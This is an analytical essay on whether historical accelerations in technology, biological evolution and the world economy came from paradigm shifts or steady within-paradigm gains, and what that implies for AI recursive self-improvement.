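# Paradigm shifts and steady gains: what past accelerations imply for AI self-improvement

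## What counts as a new paradigm, and how to divide an acceleration

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The name came later, through Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings in 2001 and 2008, and people use it loosely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost everything people have ever made. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack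 Clark, uses this strict sense and says that no system meets it yet. In the loose sense the loop is already running, since by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. OpenAI has also published concerns about such a loop, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Good's conclusion needs a further premise. A machine may be able to build a better machine and still find each improvement harder than the last, in which case progress slows down even though no human is involved. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection, and growth models can be used to calculate exactly how strong the self-improvement loop must be for progress to keep accelerating. Many forecasters instead study how earlier accelerations came about. If they came only from switching to new methods, then an AI that refines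 today's method will eventually run out of refinements. If steady gains and feedback within a method produced much of the acceleration, the loop could make a lot of progress before a new method was needed.

There are three positions on this question. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis expects today's language models to run into steep diminishing returns, so that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area) will require a different approach. Favaro and Clark think the self-improvement loop can run far within the present method, because most progress is incremental and Claude does incremental work well. Others expect AI to find the next method itself. The blogger Scott Alexander comes close to this view in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), where he expects AI researchers to speed up the search.

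All three lean on the word "paradigm", and history cannot help to choose between them until it has a fixed meaning.

### Paradigms, S-curves and the envelope

A paradigm is a basic method or physical substrate within which people make many improvements. Examples are the integrated circuit and the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. A within-paradigm gain is an improvement that refines the current method without replacing it.

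Economists of innovation took the word "paradigm" from the philosophy of science, and they often give it a social meaning. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* by Sood, James and colleagues (2012), a technological paradigm is the common platform on which scientists and engineers agree to do research. Makers of magnetic disks, for example, spent thirty years trying to improve one measure, the amount of data stored per unit of area. Such agreement should produce many small, frequent improvements. The data support this, since technologies that had already improved many times tended to improve in smaller steps with shorter waits between them.

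Improvement within a paradigm often follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as people learn what works, then flattens as the method nears its limit. Total cases in an epidemic follow the same shape because the disease runs out of people to infect. A radical innovation starts a new S-curve. Open University's *1.7 Innovation and the S-curve* gives the example of digital storage, which replaced photographic film. It met the same need but drew on different knowledge and practice.

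Successive S-curves form an envelope, which is the best performance available from any method at each date. The envelope can climb steadily for a century even though every curve beneath it flattens. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from 2026, Alexander uses the airspeed record to show this. Three or four generations of engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, each improved and then hit a ceiling. The record stopped at the last ceiling, about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next engine. So a method that reaches its ceiling may have no successor. Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, best known from computing hardware, is the much stronger claim that the envelope itself bends upward.

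Real performance records are less smooth than the textbook curve. Sood and colleagues followed 25 technologies in six markets and found that a model in which performance stands still for a while and then jumps predicted better than smooth models, including the usual S-curve formulas and Moore's law (the regular doubling of components on a chip). Moore's law did not hold for all the technologies even within a single market. A sudden step in a historical chart may therefore be part of how a single method ordinarily improves.

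It is also hard to predict when a trend will flatten. Alexander collects cases in which forecasters predicted it too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasts repeatedly projected the same for the growth of solar power. An engineer who understands ramjets can work out their limits, but nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a claim that they are near their ceiling needs evidence beyond the fact that every exponential ends.

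### Level, rate and inputs

When a technology improves faster after a new method arrives, there are several possible explanations, which arguments about AI regularly conflate. The method may have caused a one-time jump in performance, after which progress continued at its old pace. It may have raised the pace itself by leaving more room for refinement. Or the pace may have risen mostly for other reasons, such as more researchers, money or machines going into the work, or the technology beginning to help with its own development.

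A sudden jump and a change in growth rate have very different effects over time. If a technology improves 20% a year, a tenfold jump is worth about 12.6 years of progress, and the lead over the old path then stays tenfold. If growth instead rises from 20% to 30% a year, with no jump, it takes about 29 years to build the same lead, but the lead then keeps growing. The jump therefore matters more in a five-year forecast, while the change in rate matters more over half a century.

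A faster method and growing inputs are harder to tell apart, since both produce a steeper line. Measuring progress per unit of input would separate them in principle, but a new method can itself cause inputs to grow. Sood and colleagues cite earlier work on technologies that moved into a new domain and attracted far larger research budgets there. In such cases, how much credit the switch of method deserves depends on whether the money would have come anyway.

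Two natural ways of dividing the credit can give very different answers. For example, a technology might gain 20% a year and switch every 15 years to a method ten times better. Over one period, the steady gains compound to $1.2^{15}$, or about 15.4, and the switch multiplies that by 10, to about 154. Because the gains multiply, they have to be divided on a logarithmic scale, where the steady part is $\ln 15.4 \approx 2.73$ and the switch is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The switch therefore accounts for about 46% of the gain.

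That looks like strong support for the importance of new paradigms. Yet this technology never accelerates in the long run. Every 15-year period multiplies performance by 154, exactly as the one before it did, and the average growth rate stays at 40% a year forever. Write $s$ for the yearly logarithmic gain within a method, $J$ for the logarithm of the jump at each switch, and $T$ for the number of years between switches. Long-run growth is then

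$$g = s + \frac{J}{T},$$

and $g$ rises only if refinement speeds up, the jumps get bigger or the switches come more often. Two variations on the example make the difference plain.

| Case | Long-run growth per year | Switches' share of the gain | Switches' share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year, tenfold switch every 15 years | 40% | 46% | no acceleration |
| 20% a year, tenfold switch every 10 years | 51% | 56% | all of it |
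| 30% a year, tenfold switch every 15 years | 52% | 37% | none of it |

More frequent switching and faster refinement produce almost the same speed-up here. When the speed-up comes from faster refinement, new methods still account for more than a third of all progress but none of the acceleration. A historian therefore can't tell where the acceleration came from by knowing only new methods' share of progress.

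The arithmetic also assumes that the old method would have kept gaining 20% a year if nobody had replaced it, which S-curves put in doubt. If the old method was close to its ceiling, all the progress after the switch depended on the switch, including the steady 20%. Alexander reads the history of AI in roughly this way. He thinks new paradigms have let scaling continue after an old one stopped turning extra computing power into results, and that the next one will most likely start where language models leave off and proceed at the same rate. Such a paradigm would be necessary for progress to continue but would not accelerate it.

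So new methods can be necessary for progress to continue without being the cause of its acceleration. That need alone is a problem for self-improvement, because a loop confined to one method will reach that method's limit, whatever caused past accelerations. How much this matters depends on how far away the limit is, which differs greatly from one component of AI to another. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. A kernel that already reaches 50% of the possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to.

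### How finely to count

The formula depends on the number of switches, and people count them very differently. Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to current language models as neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers. Favaro and Clark give the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts model as examples of paradigm-shifting ideas. The mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only part of the network, is not on Alexander's list.

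On the longer list, the gaps between switches shrink from 43 years to seven, then five, then two. By the formula, these more frequent switches could explain an acceleration. But the entries for 2022 and 2024 could reasonably be counted as refinements of the Transformer. In that case there has been no switch since 2017, and any acceleration after that date comes from gains within the paradigm. Lists of this kind also probably exaggerate how much more frequent switches have become, since people remember the small innovations of the last few years and have forgotten those of the 1970s.

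How finely we divide progress into paradigms also affects forecasts. Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process nobody understands will last about as long as it already has. Nine years after the Transformer, the rule gives a median of nine more years until an advance of the same size, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. The median is sixteen years if we count from deep learning and two if we count from chain-of-thought reasoning.

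The Transformer shows why the disagreement persists. The argument for calling it a leap is that inventors search among separate designs, and no series of small, useful adjustments leads from one to the next. Small adjustments to a plain fully connected neural network would not produce a Transformer, just as refining the carriage did not produce the airplane.

Much of that contrast comes from the choice of starting point, though. The Transformer's real predecessors in language work were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Researchers had added attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, to recurrent translation systems about three years earlier. Self-attention, which weighs a text's words against one another, also came before the 2017 Transformer paper. That paper combined several further ideas, so the apparent leap was a series of smaller steps.

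Small steps can also add up to a large gain. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants had at one stage cut the training time by a factor of 15 through 21 separate changes, an average speedup of about 14% per change. None of these changes would be considered a landmark on its own, but their combined gain is larger than the tenfold gain from the switch in the worked example.

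Both sides can be right, because one is talking about continuity in design and the other about continuity in performance. A new design often starts out worse than the established one. Enthusiasts improve it, and it takes over once it is slightly ahead, so the record of best performance stays fairly smooth even when the design is entirely new. The early motor car, for example, owed little to the horse and at first beat it only narrowly. Performance can also jump with no change of basic method, as the stepwise records of Sood and colleagues show. A break in either design or performance therefore doesn't establish a break in the other.

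The loose definition of "paradigm" seriously weakens the argument that AI will stall. *A Bear Case* allows that the missing approach might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". If a slight tweak can count as the next paradigm, a system that tries thousands of them might well find it, and predicting a stall becomes hard to distinguish from predicting that refinement will go far. The stall argument holds only if refinement would not lead to the missing idea.

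In a workable test, an analyst first identifies the change in method without looking at the performance chart. The change counts as a new paradigm if either a limit that held back the old method no longer applies, or the rate of improvement for given inputs has changed and stayed changed. An analyst who looks for a change in the rate first, and then calls whatever happened around that time a paradigm, makes it true by definition that all accelerations come from new paradigms.

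The Transformer passes on the first criterion, regardless of how many ideas went into it. Recurrent networks had to process a text in sequence and compress the earlier words into a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer processes all the words of a training text in parallel and keeps the earlier ones available. Determining whether it also changed the slope requires measurement. None of the 21 speedrun changes passes by itself.

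Chain-of-thought reasoning is harder to classify. It looks like a refinement because it leaves the Transformer architecture unchanged, but it also removed a limit. Earlier models used roughly the same computation on each word of an answer however hard the question was, while a model that reasons at length can use far more on a difficult problem than on an easy one. By this test it counts as a new paradigm inside an older one. Anyone who calls it a refinement instead will credit much more of the AI progress since 2024 to steady gains.

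## Biological evolution: major transitions and steady adaptation

The history of life is the longest record of improvement we have, and it contains changes of method much deeper than the move from recurrent networks to Transformers. Biologists have also measured steady refinement by watching bacteria adapt for decades in constant conditions. Both kinds of evidence bear on whether refinement eventually stops producing gains, and whether small changes alone can produce a new method.

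### The major transitions

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a list of eight major transitions in evolution.

| Before | After | New unit of selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Free replicating molecules | Molecules enclosed together in protocells | Yes |
| Separate genes | Genes linked in chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA for storage, proteins for most of the work | No |
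| Bacteria and archaea | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | Yes |
| Asexual copying | Sexual reproduction | No |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | Animals, plants and fungi | Yes |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies, such as those of ants | Yes |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

According to *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*, the original definition of a major transition has two parts. In the first, units that used to reproduce independently join into a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it, so natural selection acts on the whole. The second is a new way of processing and passing on information. DNA, sex and language count as major transitions only because of the second part.

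Chromosomes show how a major transition can change what later generations are able to evolve. Separate genes compete with one another to replicate, but genes on the same chromosome replicate together. This reduces the conflict and means that genes that work well together end up in the same offspring. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* adds that organisms with chromosomes could then build up networks of genes, which loose replicators could not.

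This is the strongest case in biology for the importance of a change of substrate, and the older forms of life provide a comparison group. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that they went on living beside the new forms after a transition. Bacteria have therefore had more than three billion years to refine their way of life. They have become extremely good at it, but none has become anything like an animal, except by merging into the eukaryotic cell. The transitions count as new paradigms by the test in the previous section because they removed limits that refinement had left in place.

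It is much harder to say whether the major transitions also made evolution faster, because no common measure of performance covers both a chromosome and an ant colony. The list of transitions was never meant to show progress towards intelligence. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* argues that it mixes events with different causes, and many biologists now keep only the transitions that created a new unit of selection. The revised list excludes language and includes colonial animals such as the Portuguese man o' war.

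The transitions also needed no special process. Ordinary selection for efficiency and stability may have been enough to produce chromosomes. So the old method can at least sometimes produce the new one, and it matters how often and under what conditions this happens.

### Adaptation with everything else held fixed

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population into a flask of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply until they run out of glucose. This hundredfold growth takes about 6.6 generations, which adds up to about 2,400 generations a year. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes samples. The bacteria survive freezing, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and grow it in competition with its descendants. They define fitness as the ratio of the growth rates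 in that competition. The experiment had passed 82,000 generations when it returned to Michigan State University, according to the university's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

The size of the flask, the food and the temperature never change, so this is close to a pure measurement of within-paradigm gains at constant inputs. The gains came quickly at first and then slowed. Biologists wanted to know whether fitness was approaching a ceiling, and fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, with $w$ for fitness relative to the ancestor and $t$ for generations:

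$$w = 1 + 0.7007\,\frac{t}{t+4431} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}.$$

The curve on the left is a hyperbola, which can never rise above 1.70. The one on the right is a power law, which keeps rising ever more slowly but has no upper limit. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested both with more than 1,100 new competitions, including some from after the period used to fit the curves. Between generations 50,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 0.5% and the power law predicted 1.7%, but the bacteria gained 2.7%. All nine populations in the test were still improving.

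Fitness can rise with no visible ceiling and still rise so slowly that someone who needed results within a decade would reasonably call it a plateau. Under the power law, each doubling of the elapsed time multiplies fitness by about $2^{0.095}$, or 1.07. The first 10,000 generations brought a gain of about 46%, and the sixth 10,000 brought less than 3%. Reaching twice the ancestor's fitness would take about 286,000 generations from the start, or nearly 120 years.

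The slowdown has two main causes. A beneficial mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit. And because these bacteria reproduce asexually, beneficial mutations that arise in different cells compete instead of combining. Wiser and colleagues showed in earlier work that a simple model with these two effects produces a power law. Their model also correctly predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster. Average progress still slowed, even though a few populations had in effect evolved the ability to adapt faster.

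The exact numbers depend on the set-up. The flasks are a benign environment, and the ancestor had already spent decades in laboratories, so the easiest gains may have been made before the experiment started. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* gives these as reasons why shorter experiments under harsher conditions have sometimes produced larger gains. Fitness here also means success against a rival in the same flask, and *The stagnation paradox* notes that the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. The slowing trend still looks robust. Fink and Manhart (2026) recalculated it per growth cycle instead of per generation in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* and found the same long-term pattern, although the ranking of the twelve populations changed at almost every date.

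### The flask that began to use citrate

The medium also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. The excess is left over from a 1950 procedure in which extra citrate made penicillin more lethal. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, one population began to do so, and its flask became visibly cloudier with cells. The glucose supply had limited every population until then, so by the earlier test this was a small paradigm shift.

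Citrate use evolved in at least two steps. A duplication put the gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen, which gave the cells a weak ability to use citrate. A further mutation let them take back a compound that they expel in exchange for citrate, and they could then use all of the citrate. When researchers revived older frozen samples and let them evolve again, citrate use reappeared only rarely, and only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. This suggested that some earlier mutations had made the ability easier to evolve.

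Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, checked this by inserting the first step directly into the ancestor and into bacteria from many later dates. In the ancestor it raised fitness by about 1%, which is barely detectable. In the lineage that eventually made the switch, it lowered fitness by about 5% between roughly generations 10,000 and 20,000, but by generation 29,000 it raised fitness by 2.4%. It lowered fitness in 11 of 23 evolved strains, and by more than 20% in five of those.

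So some of the mutations that improved growth on glucose had made the first step towards using citrate harmful. Even at the beginning, when that step helped slightly, it was unlikely to spread, because many glucose mutations helped much more and the bacteria carrying them would have taken over the flask. A gain of 2.4% was enough only once the easy improvements on glucose had run out and progress had slowed, so adaptation to glucose delayed the use of citrate for years.

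In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute that rare preparatory mutations were necessary. They gave bacteria citrate as the only carbon source and obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. When they kept Lenski's medium but transferred the cultures weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared in a week or two. They mostly worked with another strain, K-12, which needs one fewer mutation than Lenski's strain because Lenski's has a broken sensor gene.

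Leon and colleagues had already responded to earlier results of this kind, arguing that such experiments hide the obstacles in Lenski's flasks because a starving cell benefits from even a feeble ability to use citrate, whatever its other genes are. That seems right as far as it goes, since the starvation results don't account for the 11 strains that the first step harmed. But those results do show that the fifteen-year wait depended as much on the choice of strain and on which traits the conditions favored as on the difficulty of the innovation.

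### Do transitions come ever faster?

One switch in one flask can't reveal a trend, so people look for one in lists of milestones. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil claims that each stage of evolution supplies better tools for the next, so the stages get shorter. His examples include DNA, which allowed faster evolutionary experiments, and the body plans of the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, which allowed organs such as the brain to develop rapidly.

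Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, supports the claim with a chart. It plots the number of years from each event to the next against how many years ago the event happened, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, running from the two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells down to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar series, in which each interval is shorter than the last by a roughly constant factor.

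As with the lists of AI landmarks, a finer memory for recent events can produce this line by itself. Suppose that a compiler picks events so that each is a fixed fraction $q$ as old as the one before. If an event happened $t$ years ago, the next one happened $qt$ years ago, and the gap between them is

$$\Delta = (1-q)\,t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log \Delta = \log t + \log(1-q).$$

Anyone who recalls a few events from the last century, a few from the last millennium and a few from the last million years will draw a straight line with a slope of one, regardless of what happened in history. A scholar in the year 1500 who recalled events in the same way would have found an acceleration that peaked around 1500.

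Kurzweil's own list has another bias. After the reptiles, it narrows from mammals to primates, the ape superfamily, the human family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group is part of the one before it, so their origins cluster towards the present. A similar list for the honeybee, from insects to Hymenoptera (wasps and their relatives), bees and the genus *Apis*, would make the honeybee seem to be the goal of an accelerating process too.

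Kurzweil replies that the trend doesn't depend on the choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same line with more scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis then merged matching events into 28 clusters, and the line remained. This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked convenient milestones, but not the objection about memory, because averaging removes only the errors on which the lists differ. People of the same era wrote all the lists, and they shared an interest in how humans came about. Modis's clusters, for example, include the first orangutan and count the domestication of fire and techniques for starting it as separate milestones.

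Human history may well have accelerated, but measured quantities such as population and economic output are much better evidence of this than lists of milestones. A fairer way to test whether biological evolution accelerated is to set the criteria for a milestone before looking at the dates. One research tradition has come close to doing this, and its milestones don't get closer together over time.

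### Hard steps and the supply of oxygen

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime of ten billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars are unrelated, so it would be odd if intelligent life usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, we should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it happened in time. The cause would be a few "hard steps", transitions that are each unlikely to occur while a planet remains habitable.

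If the steps have small chances per year $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ and must happen in order, the probability that all of them have happened by time $t$ is approximately

$$P(t) \approx \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n\, t^n}{n!}.$$

On the rare planets where all $n$ steps happen within the habitable period $T$, their dates are distributed like $n$ random points on a line of length $T$. The average gap is $T/(n+1)$, regardless of the values of $\lambda$. A step with an expected wait of a hundred billion years would leave the same average gap in the record as one with an expected wait of a trillion, because observers exist only on planets that completed both.

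*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) collects the published candidate hard steps. The five most popular are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. With five steps and a habitable period of 5 to 5.5 billion years, the formula gives 0.8 to 0.9 billion years. The match is impressive, but it rests on five uncertain dates, and some proponents have used even spacing as a criterion for choosing steps.

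If the model is right, no transition brought the next one closer. But Mills and colleagues doubt that the steps were improbable. The usual evidence is that each happened only once, which has other possible explanations. The first lineage to acquire an innovation may have filled the niche and shut out later ones, or several lineages may have acquired it and all but one died out. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* captured a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, independently of the much older capture that led to plants. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that such a capture had happened twice.

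They propose instead that the environment set the timing. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Eukaryotic cells needed perhaps 0.001% to 0.4% of today's oxygen, whereas people need more than half of today's level and an open fire needs almost 90%. Humans could therefore have survived on Earth only during the last 9% of its history. Photosynthetic organisms slowly produced the oxygen that later forms of life needed.

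Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter. Oxygen explains why the later transitions didn't happen sooner, but it is a weaker explanation of why they happened when they did. There was enough oxygen for humans about 400 million years before they appeared, and the first two candidates on the list didn't need any. Researchers also still disagree about how much oxygen the earliest animals needed and when the sea contained that much.

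The disagreement matters for any argument from evolution to technology. If Carter is right, a new paradigm comes by luck, and we can infer almost nothing about its difficulty from past intervals. Mills and colleagues' view implies that a new paradigm comes fairly reliably once an input has accumulated, so the way to anticipate one is to track that input.

### The human brain

People most often compare AI with the last candidate on the hard-steps list, and there are good arguments both for and against calling that step a new paradigm.

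Anatomy suggests that human intelligence evolved by extending what other primates already had. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Behaviour is also continuous across species. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative review that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks precursors in other species. Crows and octopuses use tools, and many animals pass learned behaviour on to their young. Human-level intelligence may even have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, with only our species surviving.

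The results, however, look like a break. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming, writing and industry all appeared within roughly the last 12,000 years, without any increase in brain size. The usual explanation is that culture accumulates, so each generation starts from what the previous one knew. This is why Maynard Smith and Szathmáry include language in their list of major transitions, while biologists who require a new unit of selection exclude it.

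A toy model shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction $f$ of the skills of its parents and adds an amount $a$ of its own. Total skill then levels off at

$$K = \frac{a}{1-f}.$$

With $f = 0.5$ the ceiling is $2a$, so culture adds little to what individuals work out for themselves. The ceiling rises to $10a$ at $f = 0.9$ and $100a$ at $f = 0.99$, and at $f = 1$ there is no ceiling. A slightly larger brain or a slightly better system of signals could have pushed $f$ from 0.9 to 0.99, so an ordinary gain within a paradigm could have raised the ceiling tenfold. Nobody has measured $f$ for early humans, so this is only a possibility.

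### What carries over to designed systems

Biological waiting times don't carry over to AI. Natural selection acts against a temporary loss even if it would lead to a later gain, so a first step that lowered fitness by 5% doomed any bacterial lineage that took it. Engineers can fund a method for years while it performs worse than the established one, if they think it will eventually win. They can also choose the target, as experimenters did when they set up conditions to favor citrate users and got them in weeks. Good ideas from different laboratories can be combined in one system, whereas in Lenski's flasks the spread of one good mutation mostly eliminates others.

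The slowdown in those flasks is more useful as a baseline for refinement when inputs stay fixed and the easiest gains come first. It is likewise a poor forecast for AI, where spending and computing power have grown enormously. To beat that baseline, a self-improving system would have to raise its own inputs or efficiency fast enough, and the populations with high mutation rates show that improving the search process somewhat may not be enough.

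Evolution shows that a blind process of small changes can reach a new paradigm, so no general law prevents refinement from leading to a new method. We can learn almost nothing from it about how reliably this happens, because we know of major transitions on only one planet and nobody can rerun them. Lenski's experiment is the closest thing to a very small rerun. Twelve populations started from practically the same bacterium in the same medium, which contained citrate as well as glucose. One population has evolved the ability to live on citrate, while the other eleven were still getting slightly better at using glucose as of early 2025.

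## The world economy: separate growth eras or one accelerating curve

The human economy has grown faster over time, unlike bacteria in an unchanging flask, which improve ever more slowly. World output may have taken thousands of years to double at first, but it doubled again between 2000 and 2019. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats the much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution as undisputed, but leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or the economy switched to a new mode of growth. Researchers have fitted both accounts to largely the same estimates.

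### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few long eras, each with its own constant growth rate. He used 54 estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce), which start two million years ago with about ten thousand people. To join an old mode $x$ to a new one $y$, he used the formula

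$$C(x,y) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}.$$

With $a = 1$, the two economies exist side by side and add up. The switch is sharper when $a$ is larger and very gradual when $a$ is near zero. The best fit has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Sharpness $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 2.4 |
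| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | 0.094 |

Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labor. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories, and the switch from farming to industry was so gradual that its midpoint in the model is 2020. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he took this as a sign that the economy was still moving toward a doubling time of 6.3 years.

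In Hanson's model, growth accelerates only when the economy switches from one exponential era to the next. Each switch raises the growth rate without a sudden jump in output. Hanson assumed this pattern when he chose exponential curves, so a good fit doesn't establish it. His model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single accelerating curve, but it has eight adjustable parameters, while a simple accelerating curve needs about three.

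Steady growth still helps explain why the faster mode didn't start earlier. Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size or density, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. In either case, growth within the old mode brings the next one closer. The new mode may also exist on a small scale long before it affects total output. The number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

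If the next switch speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of Hanson's later version gives a doubling time measured in days. In his illustration, the new growth mode is barely noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

This forecast rests on only two economic transitions and a third figure that isn't economic, the growth of animal brains before humans. Hanson also fitted a simpler version that adds up four exponentials, in which the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The timing is even less certain, with dates from 1963 to 2162 depending on which earlier mode he takes as the guide. Output has not moved towards a 6.3-year doubling time since he wrote, and the latest doubling took 19 years.

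### Growth that feeds on itself

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration without any change of mode. Let $A$ be the level of technology and $p$ the population, and let the supply of land be fixed. Output is $A p^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below one, so each extra person adds less than the last, and income per person is $A p^{\alpha-1}$. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income exceeds some level $\bar y$ and shrinks below it. Population therefore settles at

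$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Better technology supports more people. More people also improve technology, because each person has the same chance $g$ of inventing something and everyone can use the invention at no extra cost. Technology then grows at the rate $gp$, and population at the rate

$$\frac{\dot p}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p.$$

A population twice as large grows twice as fast. This is much faster than exponential growth, and it leads to an odd result. Write $y$ for population or output and let its growth rate be $s y^B$ with $B > 0$, so that $y$ grows in proportion to a power of itself above one:

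$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}.$$

Dividing by $y^{1+B}$ and integrating from a starting value $y_0$ gives

$$y_0^{-B} - y^{-B} = sBt, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \left(y_0^{-B} - sBt\right)^{-1/B}.$$

The bracket shrinks to zero at $t = y_0^{-B}/(sB)$, when $y$ becomes infinite. Since the starting growth rate is $g_0 = s y_0^B$, this time equals $1/(B g_0)$, or about 61 years at 3% growth and $B = 0.55$. Each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

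In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth stopped following the curve decades before that date.

For most of history, though, the pattern seems to hold. In Kremer's data, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. He also found a natural experiment at the end of the ice age, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

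By 1500 the regions ranked in order of size, with the largest the most advanced. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and bone needles, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance only one time in 24. But four or five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. When Kremer fitted his model to the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, while he estimated the actual density at 0.36.

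David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks to the model. These shocks feed into later growth, so an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, he estimated $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the range that the fitted model predicts. The model also implies that output will almost certainly become infinite, with a median date of 2047.

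Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that growth may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output soared and then collapsed. The date is also doubtful because, by the formula above, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about 6.5% a year at the start, and the actual rate was under 4%. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that a curve of this type, fitted to growth between 1300 and 1950, would have wrongly put the infinity late in the twentieth century.

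Roodman points out that Hanson's modes, if they continue, also lead to infinite output in finite time. Suppose the next mode doubles output every two weeks and lasts for nine doublings. It ends after 18 weeks, and with another 144-fold speed-up, the mode after it doubles output in under two and a half hours. If the eras keep shortening at this rate, their total length is finite even though the doublings never stop. Both accounts must therefore break down at some physical limit, and we can't use either to work out where it is.

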